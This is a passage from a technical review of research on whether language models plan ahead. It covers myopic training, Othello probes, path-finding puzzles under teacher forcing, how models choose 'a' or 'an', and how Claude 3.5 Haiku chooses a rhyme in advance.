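Rofin and colleagues pointed out a route that the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs leaves out. They pick one hidden state, at position $i$ and layer $k$, and sort every path by which the training signal can reach the weights:

$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the loss at position $i$ and passes through the chosen state. The pre-cached part also passes through that state but comes from losses at later positions. The shared part does not pass through the state. The shared part matters because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. Suppose information about whether a quotation is still open helps a model predict the closing mark. Weights that compute this information where it is useful will also compute it in the middle of the quotation,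 where it does not help predict the next token.

Myopic training doesn't reward a state for helping later predictions, but the model still uses the same weights at every position. Its states can therefore contain a lot of information that doesn't help predict the next token but is available to later positions. A small myopia gap, the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, shows that rewarding preparation adds little. It doesn't show that every feature in a state helps predict the next token.

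Two toy tasks compare normal and myopic models. In both, the model reads ten random tokens and then has to repeat one of them. In the easy version, the answer is the most frequent token so far, and myopic models did as well as normal ones. In the harder version, the answer is the token that most often came straight after "A". A two-layer network can solve this by recording at each position whether the previous token was "A", then collecting the marked positions. That record doesn't help predict the next random token. On this harder task, normal models got the first answer right 99% of the time, and myopic models got it right 76% of the time.

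The harder task also shows that pre-caching can happen without planning. The model stores the fact that "the previous token was A" for use at a later position, but this fact is about the past and not about what the model will write. Storing a plan also takes early computation, but most early computation may be bookkeeping of this sort, and the myopia gap counts both.

### What the shared route explains in Othello

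In the board game Othello, two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer only to predict the next move in lists of random legal moves. Earlier researchers had found that such models represent the whole board, including squares that don't affect which moves are legal next and so seem unnecessary for predicting the next token.

The researchers called a square useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. To trace how each representation arose, they trained the model once and fitted probes for the squares. They then repeated the same training and measured at every step how far each part of the gradient moved the representation toward its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means that part of the gradient helped build the representation.

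| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, as expected. The model learned them anyway, partly because they would matter for later moves, but mostly because the weights that track useful squares track all squares. Probes read useless squares less accurately than useful ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. These figures come from a single training run and the 16 central squares, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere.

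### Why is the gap small in one study and large in another?

Rofin and colleagues also trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs each, normal models reached an average loss of 2.53 and myopic models 3.29. The gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. On average, the myopic models gave the correct token less than half the probability that the normal models did.

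Model size cannot explain why the story models had the larger gap. They had four layers and states of 128 numbers, while GPT-2 had twelve layers and states of 768 numbers, so if gaps grow with size, theirs should have been smaller.

The most likely cause is that the two studies cut the gradient in different places. Attention reads a past hidden state only through its key and value, which come from multiplying the state by two sets of weights. Wu and colleagues cut the gradient at the hidden state, before these multiplications, so the key and value weights still learned from the later loss. Their myopic model could learn which parts of an existing state to pass on, but not to compute something early for later use. Rofin and colleagues cut after the multiplications. In their myopic models, the key and value weights learned only from what each position does with its own key and value, so they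 weren't trained to pass useful information to later positions. Some of the 0.76 probably comes from attention reading past states poorly and has little to do with preparation.

Training length may have contributed. The story models trained for 1,000 steps, on at most about 65 million tokens counting repeats, whereas GPT-2 trained on about 290 million. If myopic models learn more slowly, stopping early widens the gap. The texts also differ, and stories may depend more on facts set up several sentences earlier. Neither study tried both cuts on one model and one set of texts, which would take fairly little compute and help show how much each of these differences matters.

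In the story models, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well in myopic and normal versions, so simple syntax needs no pre-caching. The exception was a feature for how far into the story a token is. For this feature, the pre-cached influence exceeded the direct influence in the middle layers. The feature may help a model pace a story, but it again describes the text so far rather than a later word.

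### Do the two jobs compete?

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), Monea, Godey and colleagues start from the same division of the gradient. They reason that if each hidden state has to both predict the next token and store what later positions need, separating the two tasks should help. Their transformer has an extra position after every token. It reads the token at the first position and predicts the next token at the extra one. It keeps the cache entries from the reading positions but drops those from the prediction positions after 64 tokens.

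The new design had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five model sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. But the extra position also gives the model more computation. A control version with the extra position but without the separation had a loss only 0.019 to 0.021 higher than the new design's at every size. So separating the jobs accounts for about 0.02 of the improvement, and the additional computation accounts for the rest, which grows with size.

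That is close to the 0.02 that GPT-2 gained when it no longer had to help with later positions, although the two experiments measure somewhat different things. Both suggest that preparing for later tokens makes a model slightly worse at predicting the next one.

### Are pre-cached features the source of look-ahead?

None of these experiments shows that the features behind look-ahead are the pre-cached ones. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, which would be too expensive to retrain. They took its features from a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that re-expresses a hidden state, instead of a layer's computation, as a few active features. For each feature $w$ they removed it at one position $i$ and recorded how much the model's predictions changed from there on:

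$$Q(w)=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

$d_j$ is the change in the model's prediction of token $j$, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. If removing a feature changes the prediction of the next token by 0.02 and the predictions of the three after it by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, then $Q$ is $0.10/0.02=5$, and the feature acts mostly on later tokens. If the changes were 0.20 for the next token and 0.02 for all later tokens combined, $Q$ would be 0.1.

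Among the 14,565 features with a noticeable effect, a feature for the article "An" had one of the lowest ratios, at 0.011. A feature for class and method definitions in computer code had the highest, above 13,000. Ratios this large arise when the immediate effect is almost zero, so they do not imply a very large later effect. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were common at both ends of the scale. This makes sense for code, where an opening bracket or a definition has consequences many tokens later.

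The researchers then trained linear maps, much like those in Future Lens, to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the same hidden states. They measured how closely each feature's direction aligned with the directions the maps used. If pre-caching produced look-ahead, features with a high $Q$ should have aligned most closely. Instead, the correlation between $Q$ and alignment was negative for every map. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs and infer that look-ahead arises because neighbouring tokens need similar features, not because of implicit planning.

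For ordinary text, the first half of that inference is well supported. It fits the small gap in GPT-2 and the rapid drop in what probes can read beyond a few tokens. The second half goes further than the evidence, because $Q$ does not distinguish planning from its absence. For example, a model might have a feature for "accountant" in place before it writes "is an accountant", and use it to choose "an" over "a". Removing the feature just before the article might change the prediction of the article by 0.30 and that of the noun by 0.10. $Q$ would then be 0.33 and the feature would count as direct, even though this would be backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. A feature scores high on $Q$ only if it has little effect on the next token, which is more characteristic of information stored for later than of a plan that is already shaping the output.

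The test also averages over 14,565 features and over text from the Pile, and in most of that text, choosing a distant word early would not help a model. It would help in verse, but a few features active at the end of a line would not visibly change a correlation across so many. The result does show that a probe's success at predicting later words in ordinary prose is not evidence that the model has prepared for them.

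### When the training text supplies the answer

The off-diagonal terms can reward preparation only while it can still improve later predictions. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that ordinary training often removes this benefit. When a model trains on existing text, it predicts each token from the true preceding text, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs.

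Their test case is a simple puzzle on a graph with several arms extending from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. For example, if the centre is node 12, the arms are 12–7–31–60 and 12–45–8–22, and the goal is 22, the correct answer is 12, 45, 8, 22.

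The only hard step is choosing between 7 and 45, which depends on where each arm ends. Working backward makes this easy, because 22 comes from 8, 8 comes from 45, and 45 comes from the centre, 12. But teacher forcing supplies "12, 45" when the model has to predict 8, so the model can find 8 by looking up the connection that begins with 45. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

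Once a model has learned the lookup, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, and so is the gradient from those nodes. The remaining loss is on the first step. To reduce it, the model has to learn a whole chain of lookups at once, because a chain with one wrong link does no better than a guess. With ten candidate operations for each of four links, there are 10,000 possible chains. Predicting the right first step would still lower the loss, but training no longer provides the intermediate signals that could have led the model to it.

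The experimental results matched the argument's prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a Mamba model on 200,000 graphs. All three fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which meant about 20% accuracy on graphs with five arms. When the researchers forced a random first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Models trained to write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, learned the task.

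Another remedy hid the true answer during training by replacing it in the input with identical placeholder tokens. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and the model learned the later nodes of the path before the earlier ones, as if working backward from the goal. But on most graphs, the models could not fit even the training data.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that fiction could suffer in the same way, though they say this is hard to test. In a novel that presents a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory, the writer must have the backstory in mind from the start. A model that always sees the first two parts can learn to deduce the resolution, but may never learn to plan the backstory first.

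### Replies to the path-finding result

The failure is easy to reproduce. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports an independent run on four kinds of graph in which next-token training again did badly. The implications for language models in general are less clear. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes that if standard models cannot learn such a simple task through standard training, next-token prediction may not be sufficient for planning.

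Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found that the difficulty lies partly in how the prompt presents the graph. With shuffled connections, none of 11 training runs succeeded, whatever the number of arms. The runs still failed when the model had to predict only the first step, which makes the cheat impossible. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that the cheat does harm by using up the other training signals, because the first-step version also lacks those signals.

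Another result is harder to explain if teacher forcing fails in general. When Frydenlund kept the connections of each arm together and put the question before the graph, all 11 runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five. The models were still trained with teacher forcing and the cheat was still available, but they learned to choose the right arm once the arms were easier to recognise.

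Other replies change the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models trained to predict their own next hidden state as well as the next token. These models solve close to 100% of the path puzzles. The same work found that several objectives based on predicting more tokens made next-token prediction considerably worse. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let a model run several steps ahead in its hidden states before it chooses a token, and train those steps against the true later tokens. This beat ordinary training on mazes and Sudoku. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) attributes the success of predicting several tokens at once in a two-layer model to a solution that starts from the end node.

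The most informative reply, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), was co-written by one of the original researchers and keeps next-token training. It used one fixed graph and trained the model to memorise its connections, so the prompt contained only the end of an arm. The model then had to write the path from the centre. It succeeded on very large graphs, even for arms whose full path it had never seen, and Mamba models succeeded too.

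In memorising the connections, the model had arranged its vectors for the nodes so that those on the same arm lay close together. It could then choose the first node on the path in a single step, by finding the centre's neighbour nearest to the goal, instead of following a chain of memorised lookups, which should have been as hard to learn as before. Training on the individual connections produced this arrangement without any reward for finding paths, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues can only partly explain why.

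The difference between the two puzzles matters for language because a model that writes verse learned during training which words rhyme and which go together. That knowledge is in its weights rather than in the prompt. If it is arranged similarly, the model could identify a suitable last word at the start of a line without any search, and teacher forcing would be less of an obstacle than the original puzzle suggests. So far, though, Noroozizadeh and colleagues have evidence of this kind of reasoning only from symbolic tasks.

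## Does a model know the noun when it chooses "a" or "an"?

Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "bookkeeper". It has to choose the article before it writes the noun, so if it reliably chooses correctly, the hidden state at "is" must contain some information about the noun, or at least about its first sound.

This is the shortest possible case of backward planning, because only one word comes before the planned one. It is also a case where ordinary training clearly rewards looking ahead. Suppose an article is certain to come next, and let $P(w)$ be the probability that $w$ is the word straight after it. Then

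$$P(\text{an})=\sum_{w\ \text{starting with a vowel sound}}P(w)$$

If "accountant" has a probability of 60%, "bookkeeper" 30% and "clerk" 10%, an ideal model gives "an" a probability of 60%. A model with no information about the noun can only use how common the two articles are, and "a" is far more common. So the loss at "is", where the model predicts the article, already favours representing the noun there. Even myopic training could teach a model to do this, whereas the reward for pre-caching has to come from later positions.

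### Which models choose the right form?

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks in which a small grammatical word must agree with a later word. The a/an task uses descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which need "an". Each prompt starts with a solved example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because the models otherwise tend to leave out the article. The is/are task has 360 subtraction problems about animals, and the el/la task has Spanish descriptions of 411 nouns, whose gender determines the word for "the".

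| Task | Example prompt | Continuation | Success on the harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | "an": never at 0.6B and 1.7B, better at 4B and 8B, above 80% at 14B |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | "is": fails at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

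Accuracy on "an", the harder form, is more informative than accuracy on "a", because a model that always writes "a" gets every "a" example right. All the models scored above 80% on "a".

The small models often failed even though they could work out the answer. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smaller models usually wrote the intended noun. In the subtraction task, every model wrote the right number after the right verb. The small models also wrote it after the wrong verb, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. When the researchers forced the 14B model to write "is" before a larger number, it often wrote "1" instead, which agreed with the verb but was the wrong answer to the subtraction.

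The a/an scores may slightly understate what the models can do. They count "a" as wrong whenever the expected noun needs "an", but a model that was going to write a different noun, such as "bookkeeper", would be right to choose "a".

### From "accountant" to "an"

To find out how the 14B model correctly chooses "an", Hanna and Ameisen traced which transcoder features influence which others. At "is", features for accounting and accountants are active. These feed into features that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters, and into others that promote "an". The accounting features appear simply to represent the word or its subject, and are not specific to planning.

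The features that promote "an" resemble what *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) calls next-token neurons. These are single units in models such as GPT-2 Large whose output closely matches the vector for one token, so they tend to be more active when the model predicts that token. Attention heads in earlier layers can help predict a token by activating its neuron. In Qwen-3, the features for the coming noun seem to help predict the article in a similar way.

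To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen intervened in the model. They used a fixed rule to find planning features for every example. A feature qualified if it was active at the last word of the prompt and either promoted the coming noun or responded to it in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They then ran two experiments:

- Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero. The probability of the right article fell on "an" examples.
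- Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the planning features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, including in the 4B and 8B models.

As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting the random features to zero sometimes did some harm, but multiplying them by five did not help. So the improvement depends on which features are boosted, not just on disturbing the state.

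Neither experiment had much effect on "a" examples. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is because "a" is the default. Other features indicate that an article is due, and since "a" is much more common than "an", a model can write it without using information about the noun. The noun matters when the model has to write "an" instead. The feature diagrams fit this explanation. On "an" examples, planning features carried a larger share of the total influence on the output when the model was right than when it was wrong. On "a" examples, the difference was weaker and in the opposite direction. A correct "a" is therefore almost no evidence of planning.

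The 4B and 8B models seem to have an incomplete version of the same mechanism. When they failed on "an" examples, they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded. The two smallest models rarely had any, and the 14B model had many whether it succeeded or failed. The 4B and 8B models therefore seem to fail partly because they don't activate the noun strongly enough before the article.

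The results were much weaker in the Spanish task, where Qwen-3 had few planning features and changing them had little effect. The few that the researchers found responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender and so cannot by itself determine the choice between "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is less capable in Spanish than in English and Chinese.

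### Does the noun feature raise "an" directly?

The feature for "accountant" might point partly in the same direction as the output vector for "an". Activating it would then raise the score of "an" without a later step to determine which article the noun needs. Together with a general mechanism for promoting articles, this would be enough to produce the results above.

Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while holding the model's other features at their original values, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Under this restriction, setting them to zero did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. So most of the benefit seems to pass through intermediate features. But the test blocks all of these together, so the evidence that the "an" features are the important ones comes only from the diagrams.

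They also boosted the same planning features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is further evidence that the noun features do not promote articles directly. It also shows that planning a noun doesn't always lead a model to write "a" or "an", since "the accountant" or "her accountant" can fit a story just as well.

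The direct route seems more important in Chinese. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English does in "four head of cattle", and the noun determines which measure word to use. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten such sentences. They suppressed the planning features for one sentence's noun and boosted those from another sentence. The measure word changed to the other sentence's in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. With the other features held fixed, the effect was about half as large. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun feature can promote them without an intermediate step.

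### Is "an accountant" stored as one unit?

A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single multi-token expression, like the set phrases in the Future Lens experiments. It would then write "an" as the start of that expression, much as it writes "New" at the start of "New York", rather than choosing "an" to suit "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen reply with the subtraction task. A model is much less likely to have stored "is 1 dog left" as a unit, yet the results were similar. The models had features for "1" at the position before the verb. Setting these to zero made "is" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Changing them while holding everything else fixed had a smaller effect, though the gap between the two effects was narrower than for articles. Features for larger numbers were rarer, which may mean that the models don't represent those numbers before the verb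 or that the transcoder misses them.

In the subtraction task, a model could also choose "is" by working out that the answer is singular, without representing the number itself. Maar and colleagues call this improvisation. They tested for it in Gemma3 27B with questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and an answer beginning "Now there". They built a steering vector from the difference between questions whose answer is 1 and questions whose answer is 3, and added it at the question mark.

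On the question about keys, steering toward 1 made the model write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers put "is" into the text instead, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone did not change the number, so the steering vector must also have carried information about the number.

This works for that question, but the overall results are weaker. Across the ten test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" only 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. A single question as responsive as the one about keys would account for almost all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, steering changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3, as improvisation predicts. Maar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

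### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues' main experiment on question answering covers many more models. They paired nouns of the same kind that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart". Each noun had 18 questions that strongly suggest it, 13 for computing a steering vector and 5 for testing. They also wrote neutral questions that either noun in a pair could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Every prompt began with two solved examples, one answered "a bicycle" and the other "an airplane".

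They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they tried adding the vector at the last word of the question, at the question mark, or at the line break after it, and kept the position and layer that worked best. The best position was usually the last word, but for some models it was the question mark.

In all 23 models, steering toward the other noun also shifted the article. When a question called for "an eye" and the vector pointed toward "heart", "an" became less common and "a" more common. Steering also changed the noun, but on the suggestive questions it produced the new noun much less often than a question about that noun would have. Maar and colleagues infer that the planned answer is probably spread over several positions and layers. Steering worked better on neutral questions, where it had less to override, and more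 so in models trained to follow instructions.

The result shows that something at the end of the question affects both the article and the noun, but it doesn't show that the noun determines the article. The vector contains everything that differs on average between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, including the subject of the question and perhaps information about the coming article. If steering changed only the article, the noun could change to match, because few models would write "a eye". This effect can be strong. In Hanna and Ameisen's results, even the best models wrote the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time after the wrong article. A test could fix the article in the text, as Maar and colleagues did with "is", and check whether steering still changes the noun.

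### How the sound of the next word affects the article

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word's sound rather than its spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Language models usually learn only from text, and their tokens don't show how words are pronounced. Kim and Lee looked for the information about sound that models use to choose an article. They mainly studied the small models Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1B.

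The researchers first trained a linear probe on the token embeddings that enter the first layer, to separate words that take "an" from words that take "a". The training set was about 9,000 words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". They tested the probe on exceptions such as "hour" and "unique", where going by the first letter gives the wrong article. The probe classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. When the researchers removed the direction the probe had found, new probes could no longer separate the two groups. The models therefore seem to represent this distinction along a single direction, $\mathbf{d}$.

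To test whether the models use it, Kim and Lee created 500 artificial tokens with embeddings that resemble those of ordinary words but don't match any of them. They put each token in a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked the models for an English translation, and changed only how far the token's embedding pointed along $\mathbf{d}$. The models nearly always wrote "a" at one end of the range and mostly wrote "an" at the other.

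This is stronger evidence than the subtraction task against the idea that models store the article and noun as a single unit. No model had seen these tokens after an article, so none could have stored "an" together with one of them. But the artificial word is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a description, as it does with "accountant".

The next experiment used ordinary Wikipedia text, where the next word is not given. Kim and Lee trained Future Lens maps to predict the word after an article from the state just before the article. In the late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, much more often than for words following randomly chosen tokens. The word after the article is not always a noun, since it can be an adjective. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model's first choices matched both the article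 and the word after it, which favours predictable text.

They then used the maps in reverse to steer the article. Each map multiplies the state $\mathbf{h}$ before the article by a matrix $W$ and adds a constant. Because they required $W$ to be orthogonal, its transpose undoes the multiplication. This let them translate the sound direction $\mathbf{d}$ back into a direction $\mathbf{s}$ in the earlier state, and replace the state's component along it:

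$$\mathbf{s}=\frac{W^{\top}\mathbf{d}}{\lVert W^{\top}\mathbf{d}\rVert},\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{s})\,\mathbf{s}+\alpha\,\mathbf{s}$$

When the model would write "a", $\alpha$ is the average component in passages with "an", and vice versa. At the best layer, this switched the article in roughly 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the model (86% in Llama-3.3-70B). The method also worked for French "le" or "la" versus "l'" (75%) and Italian "un" versus "uno" (66%). These choices also depend on the sound of the next word.

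Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the next word and use its sound to choose the article. Their results support the claim that the models forecast the word. They also add a plausible intermediate step to Hanna and Ameisen's account, in which a general representation of sound links the noun to the article.

The causal evidence for the second part is less clear. Steering worked only in the last few layers, after the layer where the next word became decodable. By then, the state also contains the model's nearly finished choice of article. Since $\alpha$ comes from passages with the opposite article, the intervention may change that choice directly instead of changing the forecast. Unlike Hanna and Ameisen, Kim and Lee did not hold later computation fixed. They measured whether the article changed but not whether a different word followed, and they acknowledge that their method does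 not identify the exact computation.

They also asked the models whether an artificial word begins with a vowel sound. Changing the word along $\mathbf{d}$ had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers, even though the same change reliably affected the choice of article. A model can therefore use information about a word's sound to choose an article without using it to answer a question about that sound.

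### How large does a model have to be?

Hanna and Ameisen found that models used "an" reliably only at 14 billion parameters, while the other two studies report similar behaviour in models with about 1 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often a model chose correctly without help. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the choice at all, and Kim and Lee excluded passages where the model had chosen wrongly. A small model could do well on both tests and still write "a" too often.

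The prompts may have contributed too. Maar and colleagues used two examples, one with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen used a single example, drawn at random from a set in which 77% of the nouns take "a". An example like "a biologist" may strengthen a small model's existing preference for "a".

Training matters as well as size. Qwen-3 models without instruction training were slightly better at choosing "an" than the instruction-trained versions, but they never became reliable at choosing "is" in the subtraction task, although they could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the different emphases of the two kinds of training, and conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks. They also suggest that teacher forcing, in which a model predicts each token from the real preceding text rather than its own output, weakens the training pressure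 to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" is penalised only for that token, because the text then supplies "an" and the noun is easy to predict. A model trained on its own output would have to continue from its mistake.

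## Did Claude 3.5 Haiku choose its rhyme before writing the line?

To choose "an", a model has to anticipate only the next word, but the last word of a line of verse may be six or seven words away when the line begins. Lindsey and colleagues studied such a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Maar and colleagues call the work by Lindsey and colleagues the first study of implicit planning in poetry. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet" followed by a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking its most probable token at each step, Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

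A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line could have written the same couplet, so the text alone doesn't show how Claude wrote it. To trace how Claude produced "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes to produce a particular token.

### Building an attribution graph

The graph is made of features from a cross-layer transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define this network by two equations:

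$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ gives the activation of each of that layer's features. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The second equation estimates the output of the layer's MLP from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. In the version for Claude, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical token.

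Replacing the real MLPs with the estimates gives a "replacement model", which computes using labelled features and ordinary attention. On its own, it is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time on a test that left out easy tokens. So for each prompt, the researchers add error terms to make up for whatever the estimates missed, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

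With attention fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features:

$$h_t=\sum_{s} a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a feature for an "-it" rhyme has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 toward the feature for "rabbit", while a feature for carrots has an activation of 2 and the same weight. They contribute 2 and 1, so the rhyme feature supplies two-thirds of their combined input. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

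Because the attention patterns are fixed, the poetry study's graphs don't explain why the model attended to a particular earlier token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention went there because that "Sally" came just after "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs four months after the poetry study. The study's graphs also show only active features, so they would omit a candidate rhyme that other features had suppressed.

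The copy can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original's. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to a feature in both, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers. A plan that lasts from one line to the next passes through many layers, so the important evidence comes from changing the features in Claude itself.

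### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

In the graph for "rabbit", many of the important features were at the newline token between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second line. Claude's developers had expected it to improvise, in which case features for the rhyme and features for the meaning would have combined at the end of the second line.

Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features at the newline for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Other features promote words with an "ab" sound, which helps explain why both candidates rhyme with "grab it" and not just "it". When Claude reaches "starving", the candidate features at the newline activate features that raise the score of the token "rabbit".

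The "rabbit" features are also active when Claude reads about rabbits, and nothing marks them as part of a plan. They could be active simply because the first line mentions a carrot, which suggests rabbits. The carrot doesn't explain the "habit" features, which must come from the sound. Rhymes are of little use at the start of a line unless the model will need one later.

### Changing the planned word

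To test the graph, the researchers changed features at the newline and recorded how the second line ended. In one version of the test, the second line was already written up to "starving" and Claude supplied only the ending. In the other, Claude wrote the whole second line, 500 times for each change. The table gives the most frequent endings that Lindsey and colleagues report.

| Change at the newline | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Last word when Claude writes the whole line |
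|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | nothing above 7% | it 30%, nothing else above 1% |
| Suppress both, add "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "-it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
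| Suppress the "-it" rhyme, add an "-ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

Suppressing "rabbit" after a fixed opening led Claude to write "His hunger was like a starving habit" 95% of the time. That line makes little sense, and a model that waited until the last word to choose by rhyme and meaning would have had better options. Claude seems to have used the candidate that remained at the newline, even though it didn't suit the line. Suppressing the rhyme instead led Claude to write "jaguar" or "cobra", which suit "starving" but don't rhyme. So the rhyme depended on the features at the newline, but Claude still got the meaning from the line itself.

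The results for whole lines show that Claude had a few likely endings at the newline but had not settled on one. Without any intervention, only 22% of the sampled lines ended in "rabbit". More ended in "habit", and just as many ended in "it", as in "Like a rabbit, he just had to have it". The figure for "rabbit" had risen to 81% by the time Claude had written "like a starving", so the words in between partly determined the ending.

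According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, Claude turns to "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit". That holds for the most probable continuation of "His hunger was" and for the last word alone. When Claude wrote the whole line, however, "habit" fell from 34% to 26% and "it" became more common. Suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" barely reduced how often Claude ended the line with "it". Claude may represent that ending with other features, or it may not need to plan the ending, since a writer can add "it" to many verbs at the last moment.

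### Does the plan shape the words before it?

Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph for the word "like", which Claude wrote right after "His hunger was". The "rabbit" features at the newline were active in this graph too, and they promoted features for comparisons that end in a noun, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The suppression changed the very next word, and the new phrase leads naturally to "habit", the other candidate. This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, over several words.

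The results for "green" also support this conclusion, though less obviously. With the line fixed up to "starving", the researchers added the "green" feature at 15 times its maximum activation. The three most common endings all finished on "green", but together they made up only 41% of the total. Two of them put another noun first, as in "a starving gremlin green", perhaps because "green" didn't fit directly after "starving". When Claude wrote the whole line itself, adding the feature at one-third of that strength produced "green" 73% of the time, in lines such as "freeing it from the garden's green". If the feature acted only on the last word, letting Claude choose the earlier words should have made much less difference.

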